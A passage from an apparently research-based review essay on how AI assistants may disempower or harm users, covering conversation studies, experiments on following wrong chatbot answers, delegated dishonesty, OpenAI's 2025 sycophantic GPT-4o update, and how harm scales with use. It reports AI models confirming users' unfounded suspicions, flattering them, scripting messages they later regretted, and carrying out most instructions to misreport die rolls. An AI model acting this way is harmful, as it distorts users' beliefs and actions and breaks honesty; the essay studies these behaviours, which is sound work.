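| Action | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

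Reality distortion, the most common severe problem, appeared in only about one conversation in 1,300, though even a low rate can involve many people when use is this wide. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

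Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing too readily with what users already suspected than by making things up, which it seldom did. Some users described a glitch or an odd remark at work as proof that relatives or government agents were watching them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". These conversations tended to escalate, with each agreement supporting a larger claim. In the value judgment cases, users asked whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In the action cases, it wrote whole romantic messages, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them, and users came back for more.

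Users nearly always asked for these judgments, but some later wished they had made them themselves. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many of these users regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, as one would expect of people who still held those beliefs.

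The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. They could also be lower, because the software may misjudge harmless conversations. If it wrongly rated one in 2,000 of them as severe reality distortion, about two-thirds of the severe cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the software's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but this test counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". They caution against treating their figures as precise, and users of other assistants may behave differently.

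### The rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment grew over the year, with a sharp increase around June, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment became more common in the summer and then less common.

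People had begun to rate more conversations about personal matters, but that does not fully explain the rise, because the rate also grew within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and a change caused only by new models should have appeared more suddenly.

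Better models could have caused part of the rise by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations a month, and 20 of them involve serious potential for disempowerment. If the model improves and users submit 300 fewer complaints about simple errors, the same 20 conversations make up 2.9% of the total instead of 2%. Sharma and colleagues do not know which explanation is right.

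### Following an assistant that is wrong

Conversation records cannot show what a person would have concluded alone. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with seven questions for which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

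In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly set it to give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, always with a short, confident explanation. People working alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when it gave a wrong answer, they adopted it 80% of the time.

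Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. It resembles automation bias, but they intend it to cover a broader habit of relying on AI in place of one's own thinking.

The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people often give anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure, although it includes questions on which people never consulted the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only the questions people asked it about, they got about 27 fewer questions right for every 100 wrong answers it gave. So on about a third of the questions where they copied a wrong answer, they would have been right on their own.

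Consulting the chatbot was still reasonable. Even though half its answers were wrong, people who had it averaged about 51% overall, about five points higher than people working alone. If they had consulted and believed it just as often, it would have raised their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. It is more worrying that their confidence was 12 points higher on a 100-point scale, a larger difference than the one in accuracy.

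In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants were more careful, rejecting 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also did better without the chatbot, getting 64% of answers right, compared with 42% for the others. When the chatbot was wrong, those scores fell to 46% and 31%, a drop of a little over a quarter in both groups. Payment and feedback made people better at the questions, but did not clearly make them less vulnerable to bad advice.

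*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who saw an AI's answer were less willing to admit that they did not know, even when the answer was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. The AI in this experiment was almost always wrong, so the result may not carry over to an assistant that is usually right. People who accept such an assistant's answer instead of saying "I don't know" will often be correct.

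These experiments concern questions with correct answers, which few people would mind leaving to a machine. Personal and political judgments are different because no answer sheet can show that the assistant was wrong. Sharma and colleagues cite two studies of such judgments. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of an issue, and the opinions in their texts shifted. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it.

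### Delegating a lie

An assistant can act against a person's values even when it does roughly what the person asked. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported each result. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

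The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them. Some wrote out which number the machine should report for each roll. Others picked one of three sets of past reports for it to learn from: honest, sometimes dishonest or always six. The rest turned a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

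| Who reported the rolls | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following exact rules | About 75% |
| A machine trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal on a dial | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people gave very similar results, although this time participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

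Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they do not have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes "if I roll a two, report a six" knows exactly what she is doing, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets her leave the details to the machine. The dial also makes the honest choice easier to miss. If only the "maximize accuracy" end counted as honest, someone who chose a position at random would look honest 14% of the time, which is close to the actual result. Some participants may have chosen a middle position out of carelessness rather than greed, without thinking of it as cheating, though the machine would still have misreported rolls for them.

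The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether a machine receives them. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions called for some cheating, and those written for machines called for no more cheating than those written for people. In a version of the game about declaring income for tax, the difference was small. Participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

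The larger difference was in how often agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The most effective remedy was adding a sentence to the user's instructions that explicitly forbade false reports of the die. A general reminder about fairness did less. The four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the exact rates may have changed. But a person who delegates to a human assistant has some protection against her own worst instructions, because the assistant may refuse. She loses that protection if she delegates to a machine that complies.

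Whether these participants gave up a judgment they would have wanted to keep depends on what they valued. If they cared about honesty and the dial let them act against it without noticing, that would be a clear case of action distortion. But if they cared mainly about not feeling like liars, the machine gave them what they wanted. Köbis and colleagues asked participants in the later experiments, who had both done the task and delegated it, which they would prefer in future. In both the die game and the tax game, 74% said they would rather do it themselves, including most of those who had cheated. This is fairly direct evidence that many people would want to keep this decision, though they might choose differently on a busy day.

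### Checking an agent

When an assistant only gives advice, the user has a last chance to reconsider before acting. A man who asks for help with a message to his ex-wife still has to send it himself, and may notice that it does not sound like him. An agent with access to his email can send it for him. Having to act on the advice themselves does not guarantee that people will reconsider it, since the people who told Claude "it wasn't me" had that chance and missed it.

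People will probably often give agents vague instructions, since few who ask for the cheapest hotel will list everything they do not want the agent to do to get it. Köbis and colleagues point to a writing tool that took general guidance from users and produced reviews containing specific false claims. The US Federal Trade Commission acted against its maker in 2024. A user of such a tool could publish false claims without intending to if she did not read the review closely.

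None of the experiments described here followed people while an agent bought or booked things for them, so they cannot show how often users check its work. Companies could measure how often users open the details of a purchase before approving it, but users may open a page without reading it. A better test would be to have an agent, with participants' consent, book the wrong night in one hotel reservation out of twenty, and count how many people notice before paying. Researchers could also have the agent make choices that are not mistakes but that some users would dislike, such as saving $30 by flying at five in the morning. Another program could catch the wrong date by comparing the booking with the request, but only the traveller can decide whether the early flight is worth the saving.

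If people caught most of the wrong dates but approved the early flights, an approval button for each booking would protect them from errors but give them little say in the agent's choices. Researchers could ask them a week later whether they were content with those choices. Many probably would be, and for them skipping the check would have been a good way to save time.

### Does approval show that an assistant served its user well?

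Defenders of these products can point out that users like them. With feeds, the posts people reacted to already differed from the posts they said they wanted. A thumbs-up for an assistant's answer seems more trustworthy than a reaction to a post, because the user has stopped to give an opinion.

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that was not theirs. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only when users notice it. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so the ratings can't show whether the same users would have liked a more challenging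 reply just as much.

To see what happens when developers train on such ratings, Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, the software that scores answers during training. They created 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the preference model scored highest from smaller or larger groups of these. If the model rewarded disempowerment, the share of disempowering replies among those selected should have risen with group size, but it barely changed. The preference model thus favoured these replies less than users' ratings would suggest, but training with it would not get rid of them either.

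On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the changes had weakened its main training signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's memory strengthened the effect. Some expert testers felt uneasy about the way the model communicated, but the company had no test for excessive agreement. It released the update because its other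 tests, including small trials with users, looked good.

This episode counts against using approval as proof of good service, since approval helped cause the problem and then did not reveal it. But the update also provoked a public backlash within days. Users who liked one agreeable answer apparently disliked an assistant that agreed with everything. They could object because the change was sudden and obvious, and a slower change in the same direction might have gone unnoticed.

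### The effect of being told you are right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects people's judgment of their own behaviour. They first compared 11 models with human advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

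Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after flattery than after criticism.

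| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Judging by the margins of error, the effect sizes in the live chat were roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for making amends. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed either rating. Labelling replies as AI-written or making their tone cooler would therefore probably do little to protect users.

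Participants also preferred the flattering chatbot. In the October 2025 version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the live-chat participants rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the critical one. Someone who asks for an outside view of a quarrel may therefore hear her own view repeated and value it as impartial advice.

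The experiments share a weakness in that the other chatbot was not neutral. In the live chat, the researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No group discussed the quarrel with an even-handed chatbot, and no group went without a chatbot. Part of the gap could therefore come from criticism making people feel guiltier, rather than from flattery making them feel more righteous. Participants in the live chat also brought quarrels that no forum had judged, so some of them may have had nothing to apologise for.

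### Compared with what?

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, accepts that flattery had the effects Cheng and colleagues measured but denies that this makes chatbots harmful to their users. The effect of using a chatbot depends on what a person would have done otherwise. After a row with her sister, a woman without a chatbot might ring a friend, complain to her husband or lie awake going over it alone, but she probably wouldn't consult a machine primed to condemn her. The friend or the husband might take her side even more firmly than ChatGPT would.

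The same objection applies to the comparison between models and people. The human advice came from strangers on Reddit and professional columnists, who can be blunt without risking a friendship. The 49% figure is therefore not evidence that chatbots are more flattering than the people their users would normally turn to.

How much chatbots help people with questions of fact depends on what they are compared with. Tappin describes experiments in which people explored topics such as US crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with an ordinary internet search or not at all. Those who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who looked nothing up, but did no better or worse than those who searched the internet. Compared with material written by scientific bodies, chatbots have sometimes done as well or better and sometimes worse.

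Tappin's point is sound, but it does not show that chatbots are harmless. He gives no measurements of how flattering spouses and friends are, and says they may turn out to be less flattering than chatbots. A friend may also know the sister, remember earlier quarrels and lose patience when they keep happening, and a rating of flattery would miss these differences from a chatbot.

To answer him, researchers would first need to know what chatbot advice replaces. They could ask several thousand people to keep a diary of every personal problem they wanted advice about, whom or what they consulted, and whom they would have consulted otherwise. People are not very good at guessing what they would have done, so the researchers could also ask a random subset to go without chatbots for a month and record where they turned instead.

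A trial could then recruit people who have just had a quarrel and are about to ask an assistant about it. One group would use an ordinary commercial assistant. Another would use the same model with instructions to consider both sides without condemning anyone. The third would deal with the quarrel however they normally would without AI. Everyone would say how far they thought they were in the right before and after getting any advice, which would show whose minds had changed. A month later, the researchers would ask participants whether they had made amends, were still on speaking terms with the other person, and stood by what they had done. Where possible, they would ask the other person too.

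If the true difference in making amends were half as large as in the live chat, the trial would need about 930 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If users of the ordinary assistant made amends less often than people without AI, and more often wished they had acted differently, Tappin's objection would fail for this kind of advice, and flattery would be worsening a judgment they wanted to make well. If they instead did as well as people without AI but worse than users of the even-handed assistant, Knox and colleagues would still call the ordinary assistant harmful, but by Tappin's standard it would not have harmed them.

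## Does harm grow in step with use, or faster?

A trial that settled how much an assistant harms its users today would not show how much harm it will do when twice as many people use it, or when it remembers years of their conversations. A simple formula separates the things that could change:

total harm = users × interactions per user × rate of harm × severity

Total harm grows in step with use if the rate (the share of interactions that do harm) and the severity of each case stay the same. It grows faster if they rise with use, and more slowly if they fall. For example, if only the number of users doubles, total harm doubles. If deeper integration, such as a longer memory, also raises the rate by half, total harm triples (2 × 1.5 = 3).

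ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about half between October 2025 and December 2026, from more than 800 million to about 1.2 billion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than when they joined. If messages per user had also risen by 50% between those dates, total use would be about 2.25 times what it was. The true figure is probably lower, because the increase in messages describes people who joined recently and leaves out accounts that were silent for their first 28 days. Neither increase shows whether the rate of harm has changed.

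### From conversations to people

Researchers often report the share of conversations that go wrong, but the share of users affected can be much higher. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong and each user has 300 conversations a year. If every conversation carries the same independent risk, the chance that all 300 go well is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so about 26% of users have at least one conversation that goes wrong during the year. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in about one in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, under the same assumptions, about 21% of users would be affected each year.

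But the risk is unlikely to be the same for everyone. A thousand users with 300 conversations each would produce about 300 cases. If those cases were spread at random, they would affect about 259 people, most of them only once. If they all happened to 30 people in the middle of a crisis, they would affect only 3% of users, with an average of ten cases each. Ten bad conversations may also do more damage to one person than they would if spread across ten people, especially if each builds on the one before.

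How fast harm grows also depends on how many bad conversations it takes to hurt someone. The table shows what happens when each person's use doubles but the chance that a conversation is bad stays at one in 1,000.

| What it takes to harm someone in a year | Harmed at 300 conversations | Harmed at 600 conversations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad conversation | 26% | 45% | 1.7 times |
| Three bad conversations | 0.36% | 2.3% | 6.5 times |

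If one bad conversation is enough to harm someone, the number of people harmed grows more slowly than use, because some of the additional bad conversations happen to people already harmed. If it takes three, the number grows much faster. CFG's idea that many small exposures add up would therefore mean faster growth even if no single conversation became more dangerous. The threshold of three is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

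There is good evidence that emotional use of chatbots is concentrated in a minority of users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to look for signs such as loneliness, affection and requests for support in the voice conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most users showed most of these signs in less than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

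People in distress also seem more likely to turn to AI for mental health support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have done so, compared with almost half of those with severe psychological distress. An average risk per conversation is probably a poor estimate of the risk to either group.

### OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance

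OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the best-known published rates, reports that about 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages in a given week showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Based on Platformer's figure of more than 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Gizmodo put the number of such messages at 5.4 million, or about 4.5 for each person flagged.

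These figures also show that messages with signs of attachment are clustered among relatively few users. The figures imply about 18 billion messages a week, or 22 to 23 per user. If each message had an independent 0.03% chance of showing signs of attachment, about 0.67% of users would send at least one such message in a week. OpenAI's figure is less than a quarter of that. Part of the gap may be because some people send far more messages than others.

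A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people show signs of attachment every week, the yearly figure is also 0.15%, and 1.2 million people have a lasting attachment. If each week's 0.15% were a fresh random draw, about 7.5% of users, or 60 million people, would be flagged during the year, most of them after one intense week. The published figures are compatible with both possibilities, which call for very different levels of concern.

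OpenAI measured signs of risk, not harm, and had only users' messages to work from. One sign was an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which comes close to emotional dependence. The company accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If its software wrongly flagged just one user in 1,000, two-thirds of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The software could also miss people who depend on ChatGPT but never reveal it in their messages.

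The same publication estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures are weaker evidence of harm from ChatGPT, because people have suicidal thoughts and psychosis without it. The number of such people among ChatGPT's users would grow with the user base even if the product helped every one of them. Attachment to ChatGPT, by contrast, cannot exist without ChatGPT, though it may do no harm.

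OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new rate. If the rate of 0.15% still held at 1.2 billion users, 1.8 million people a week would show signs of attachment. This calculation assumes that risk grows in step with use, so it cannot be evidence for that claim. A later figure might not settle the question either, because OpenAI has warned that its methods will change and that new measurements may not be comparable with old ones.

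### Memory and personalisation

Integration could raise the rate of harm through memory, which can make a chatbot more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a memory profile of the user produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied between models, and some became more agreeable even when the added text had nothing to do with the user. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, also found that they used more deferential and agreeing language when memory was switched on.

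These tests measured only the models' replies, but *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied people. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, analysed data from 992 adults who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot that could draw on their earlier sessions, one that had their answers to a long questionnaire about their lives, or one that had no information about them.

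How close people felt to the chatbot depended much more on the number of sessions than on whether it remembered them. Closeness ratings rose day by day from about 3.9 to 4.5, but memory made almost no difference. Given the margin of error, it is unlikely to have added more than about 0.3 points. Memory also did not make people more willing to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. In an exploratory result, the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them.

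This is evidence against a large, quick effect of chatbot memory, but it is weak evidence about a slow one, because after five days a chatbot has stored little about the user.

Different kinds of personalisation may have different effects. In the same trial, people in the memory group and in the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but people whose chatbot drew on the questionnaire did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which recites facts from a form seems more like a machine and less like a replacement for a friend. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, though, so the loss of comfort may have come from something else, such as spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

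Voice is another form of integration. In ordinary use, where people choose whether to speak or type, Phang and colleagues found that most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned voice or text at random, the chatbot's own messages showed emotional signs more often in text. The gap in ordinary use may therefore come largely from who uses voice and what they want to talk about.

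A chatbot's manner can also lead people to interact with AI more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people talked to an AI adjusted to seek a relationship with them, and others talked to one that avoided this. The first group's intention to seek AI companionship in future ended up 5.8 percentage points higher. If they acted on that intention, emotional conversations would lead to more such conversations. But the effect peaked when the AI was only moderately relationship-seeking.

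### Fewer people to turn to

The rate of harm could also rise because of what other users do. Suppose a woman has four friends she can call on a bad evening, and each is unavailable half the time. The chance that she reaches nobody is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If her friends start spending some evenings with chatbots and each becomes unavailable 70% of the time, the chance rises to 24%. Each friend is only 40% more likely to be unavailable, but she reaches nobody nearly four times as often. These numbers are invented, and a friend who is using a chatbot can usually still answer the phone.

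People might also stop ringing friends who are available. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a majority of people chose a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because it was easy to talk to and they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice. The paper argues that this effortless understanding can raise the standard by which people judge their human relationships. If two friends come to find each other hard work, each has less reason to make an effort for the other, and harm could grow faster than use. A study of separate individuals cannot show whether this happens, because that would require measuring both friends.

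### Apps that students would pay to remove

The evidence that other people's use can do harm is better for social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and then how much if other students gave it up too. Some answers could lead to a real offer to pay them.

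| Choice for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone while everyone else stays | Would need to be paid $55 | Would need to be paid $47 |
| Leave when all other participants have been asked to leave | Would need to be paid $39 | Would need to be paid $37 |
| Have all participants leave, including themselves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

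Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist. Based on the table, being on TikTok is worth $55 more to the average user than being the only one off it, but $24 less than nobody having it. Being the only one off it is therefore about $79 worse than a campus without TikTok. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

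About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something to have everyone leave the app, which means many others were glad to have it. Students who did not use the apps were even keener for everyone to leave, and including them raises the average amount students would pay to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. This is direct evidence that the apps harm people who do not use them. A trial comparing users with non-users would record that harm as a benefit of using the app.

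*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, explains why such harm could grow faster than use. Early adopters join when hardly anyone else has, so most of them like the product. Each new member makes it a little worse to stay out. Suppose staying out costs a student $1 for every member, and she would find the app itself a $30 nuisance. She stays out while it has 20 members but joins when it has 40, which adds to the pressure on the next student. The first members gained from the app, but an increasing share of the later ones would rather it had never existed.

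This account of how the trap grew is a theory, because the experiment measured its size only once, in 2023, when each app was already popular. The exact amounts are also uncertain. Only about half of the people who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study, and they may have disliked the apps more than most. Participants knew that the mass deactivation would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at their university, and those in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay to have everyone leave, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app.

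The result might instead reflect students' dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone use. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Students on average wanted to keep those, and just 5% preferred a world without them, so a general dislike of apps cannot explain the result.

Nobody has run this experiment on chatbots. Companion chatbots seem less likely to create such a trap, since someone who avoids them does not miss her friends' posts. Assistants could create one where people compete. For example, a student might prefer that nobody used an assistant for coursework but use one because her classmates do. When an assistant gives many people the same advice, the advice can also do more harm as more of them follow it, as in Critch and Russell's example of the overcrowded park.

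### Why harm might grow more slowly

Users might learn to protect themselves. A man who has sent his ex-wife an AI-written message that did not sound like him may write the next one himself. Phang and colleagues tracked heavy users for up to three months and found that emotional signs mostly stayed level or became less frequent, though they increased in a minority. This is evidence against most heavy users becoming dependent, but it does not show that they learned caution, because some may have started using voice mode during a bad month that then passed.

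Other evidence suggests that experience makes people more trusting. Over the five days of Akbulut and colleagues' trial, participants came to rate the chatbot as more competent and useful, and became more inclined to take its advice. That may have been sensible if the advice was good, but learning from experience slows harm only if people find out when the advice was bad.

Safer models are a stronger reason to expect harm to grow more slowly than use. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update led to about 80% fewer undesirable replies to users who showed emotional reliance. Use would have to grow fivefold to bring the number of such replies back to its old level. Even if use has grown to 2.25 times its level then, the number would be 45% of what it was before the update. This assumes that later models behave as well as that one did.

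Independent evidence shows a smaller improvement. Clinicians who judged replies to difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the newer model than from GPT-4o. This comparison used an older model as its baseline and deliberately hard cases, so it does not contradict the 80% figure. But if 42% were the true improvement in everyday use, the same growth in use would leave about 30% more undesirable replies than before. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were desirable.

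Dependence may build up over many replies even if each one is good. OpenAI has begun working on risks that become clear only over time, but it is starting with self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance. An update can also make a model worse for all its users at once, as happened in April 2025 with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Harm would also grow more slowly than use if the most vulnerable people were the first to adopt a product. Suppose 1% of a companion app's first 100 million users come to harm, but only 0.2% of the next 100 million, who are less lonely. The number of users doubles while the number harmed rises by a fifth, from 1 million to 1.2 million. The average rate falls from 1% to 0.6%, although the app has become no safer for anyone.

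OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) confirms that the mix of users is changing, with growth across age groups and a rising share of users with typically feminine names. It does not show whether newer users are more or less vulnerable. ChatGPT's early users may have been programmers and students who had little need for comfort. If so, lonelier people could be joining now. Bursztyn and colleagues expect the people who join social media late to be the ones it makes worse off. The order in which people adopt a product could therefore speed up the growth of harm or slow it down.

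### A model with tipping points

The most alarming way for harm to grow faster than use would be a tipping point, beyond which a small increase in AI's influence starts a decline that continues on its own. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen to human thinking. The model tracks fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what people have learned) and the capability of machines.

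Reasoning helps people gain knowledge, and knowledge helps them reason. Without AI, the two settle at about 88 and 105 on an IQ-like scale where 100 is average. AI can strengthen or weaken each of these links, and its influence follows an S-shaped curve as machines become more capable relative to people. When machine capability rises from 54% of the human level to 100%, AI's influence rises from 8% of its maximum to 50%, so influence grows about sixfold while capability less than doubles.

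Suppose AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge, because people learn less from problems they let an assistant solve. Their knowledge then falls, and their reasoning falls with it. This makes machines more capable relative to people, which weakens the link further. Both abilities settle at a lower level only if this loop is weak enough.

The table simplifies one version of the model, in which AI's maximum effect is 1.5 times the original strength of the link. The left column gives the part of machine capability that does not depend on human ability. The arrows show which way knowledge moves from each starting level. The thresholds in the left column come from the model, but the levels of knowledge in bold are invented.

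| Independent machine capability | Where knowledge drifts |
|---|---|
| Below 8.84 | 0 → → → → → → → **95** ← 100 |
| From 8.84 to 11.98 | 0 ← ← ← **60** → → **80** ← ← 100 |
| Above 11.98 | 0 ← ← ← ← ← ← ← ← ← 100 |

In the top row, a society whose knowledge drops to 50, perhaps because schools close for several years, recovers to 95. In the middle row, it can recover from a drop to 70 but not from a drop to 50. As machines become more capable, the levels of 60 and 80 move closer together until they meet at the tipping point. After that, even a society that starts at 95 keeps losing knowledge. A society also recovers more slowly from small setbacks as it nears the tipping point, and this slowing could in principle serve as a warning.

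None of this is evidence that such tipping points exist. Jolakoski and colleagues tried many effect sizes in their equations rather than estimating AI's effects from data, and they know of no record that follows people's abilities through years of AI use. If AI weakens only the link from reasoning to knowledge, a tipping point first appears when AI's maximum effect is 1.234 times the strength of that link. At its maximum, an effect that large would make reasoning reduce knowledge instead of adding to it. That is a strong assumption, and studies of people who skipped some practice problems do not come close to supporting it.

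The same equations can also produce good outcomes. If AI makes reasoning sufficiently better at producing knowledge, both abilities end up higher than they would without AI, even if AI also weakens reasoning directly. With other settings, the two abilities rise and fall in a cycle lasting 31.5 years. Because the model allows decline, improvement and cycles, it can be used to check that an argument is consistent but not to predict which outcome will occur. It also treats everyone as one average mind, so it leaves out the differences between people that matter so much in the ChatGPT records.

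Effects can last without a tipping point. The political influence of X's algorithm persisted after researchers switched the algorithm off, but users could still unfollow the accounts it had led them to. A society past a tipping point, by contrast, would keep declining unless something else changed.

### Data that would tell the patterns apart

To find out how harm grows with use, researchers need to measure it at three or more levels, because a straight line will fit any two points. They could randomly assign people who already use a chatbot to 10, 30 or 90 minutes a day for six months, and compare how many become dependent. Phang and colleagues found that dependence and problematic use increased significantly only among the heaviest users in the month-long ChatGPT trial. That would be consistent with harm growing faster than use, but those people chose how much time they spent with the chatbot.

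Companies could test integration by switching off memory for randomly chosen users. If 0.15% of users show signs of attachment without memory and 0.225% do with it, the test would need about 52,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company would also have to follow up some of the users it flagged for attachment, and some it did not, to find out whether they had lost friends, sleep or work.

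To track the rate over time, OpenAI could apply the same version of its software to conversations from October 2025 and each later quarter, and report the results separately by the year people joined and how much they use ChatGPT. If the overall rate fell but stayed the same among people who joined in 2023, the arrival of less vulnerable users would be a better explanation than safer models. If the rate rose among people who joined at the same time and didn't increase their use, something other than who uses ChatGPT or how much they use it would be making it riskier. The company could also report how many people flagged in one week are flagged again a month later.

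Even these records would miss harm to people who do not use the product. To measure it, researchers could offer an assistant or a companion app to 20% of students at some randomly chosen colleges, 50% at others and 80% at the rest, and measure harm among all the students. If harm grows in step with use, colleges where 80% of students have the product should have four times as much harm as colleges where 20% do. If they have ten times as much, and students without the product are also worse off there, other people's use is adding to the harm. If they have only twice as much, harm is growing more slowly than use.

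## Do laws and product changes reduce the harm?

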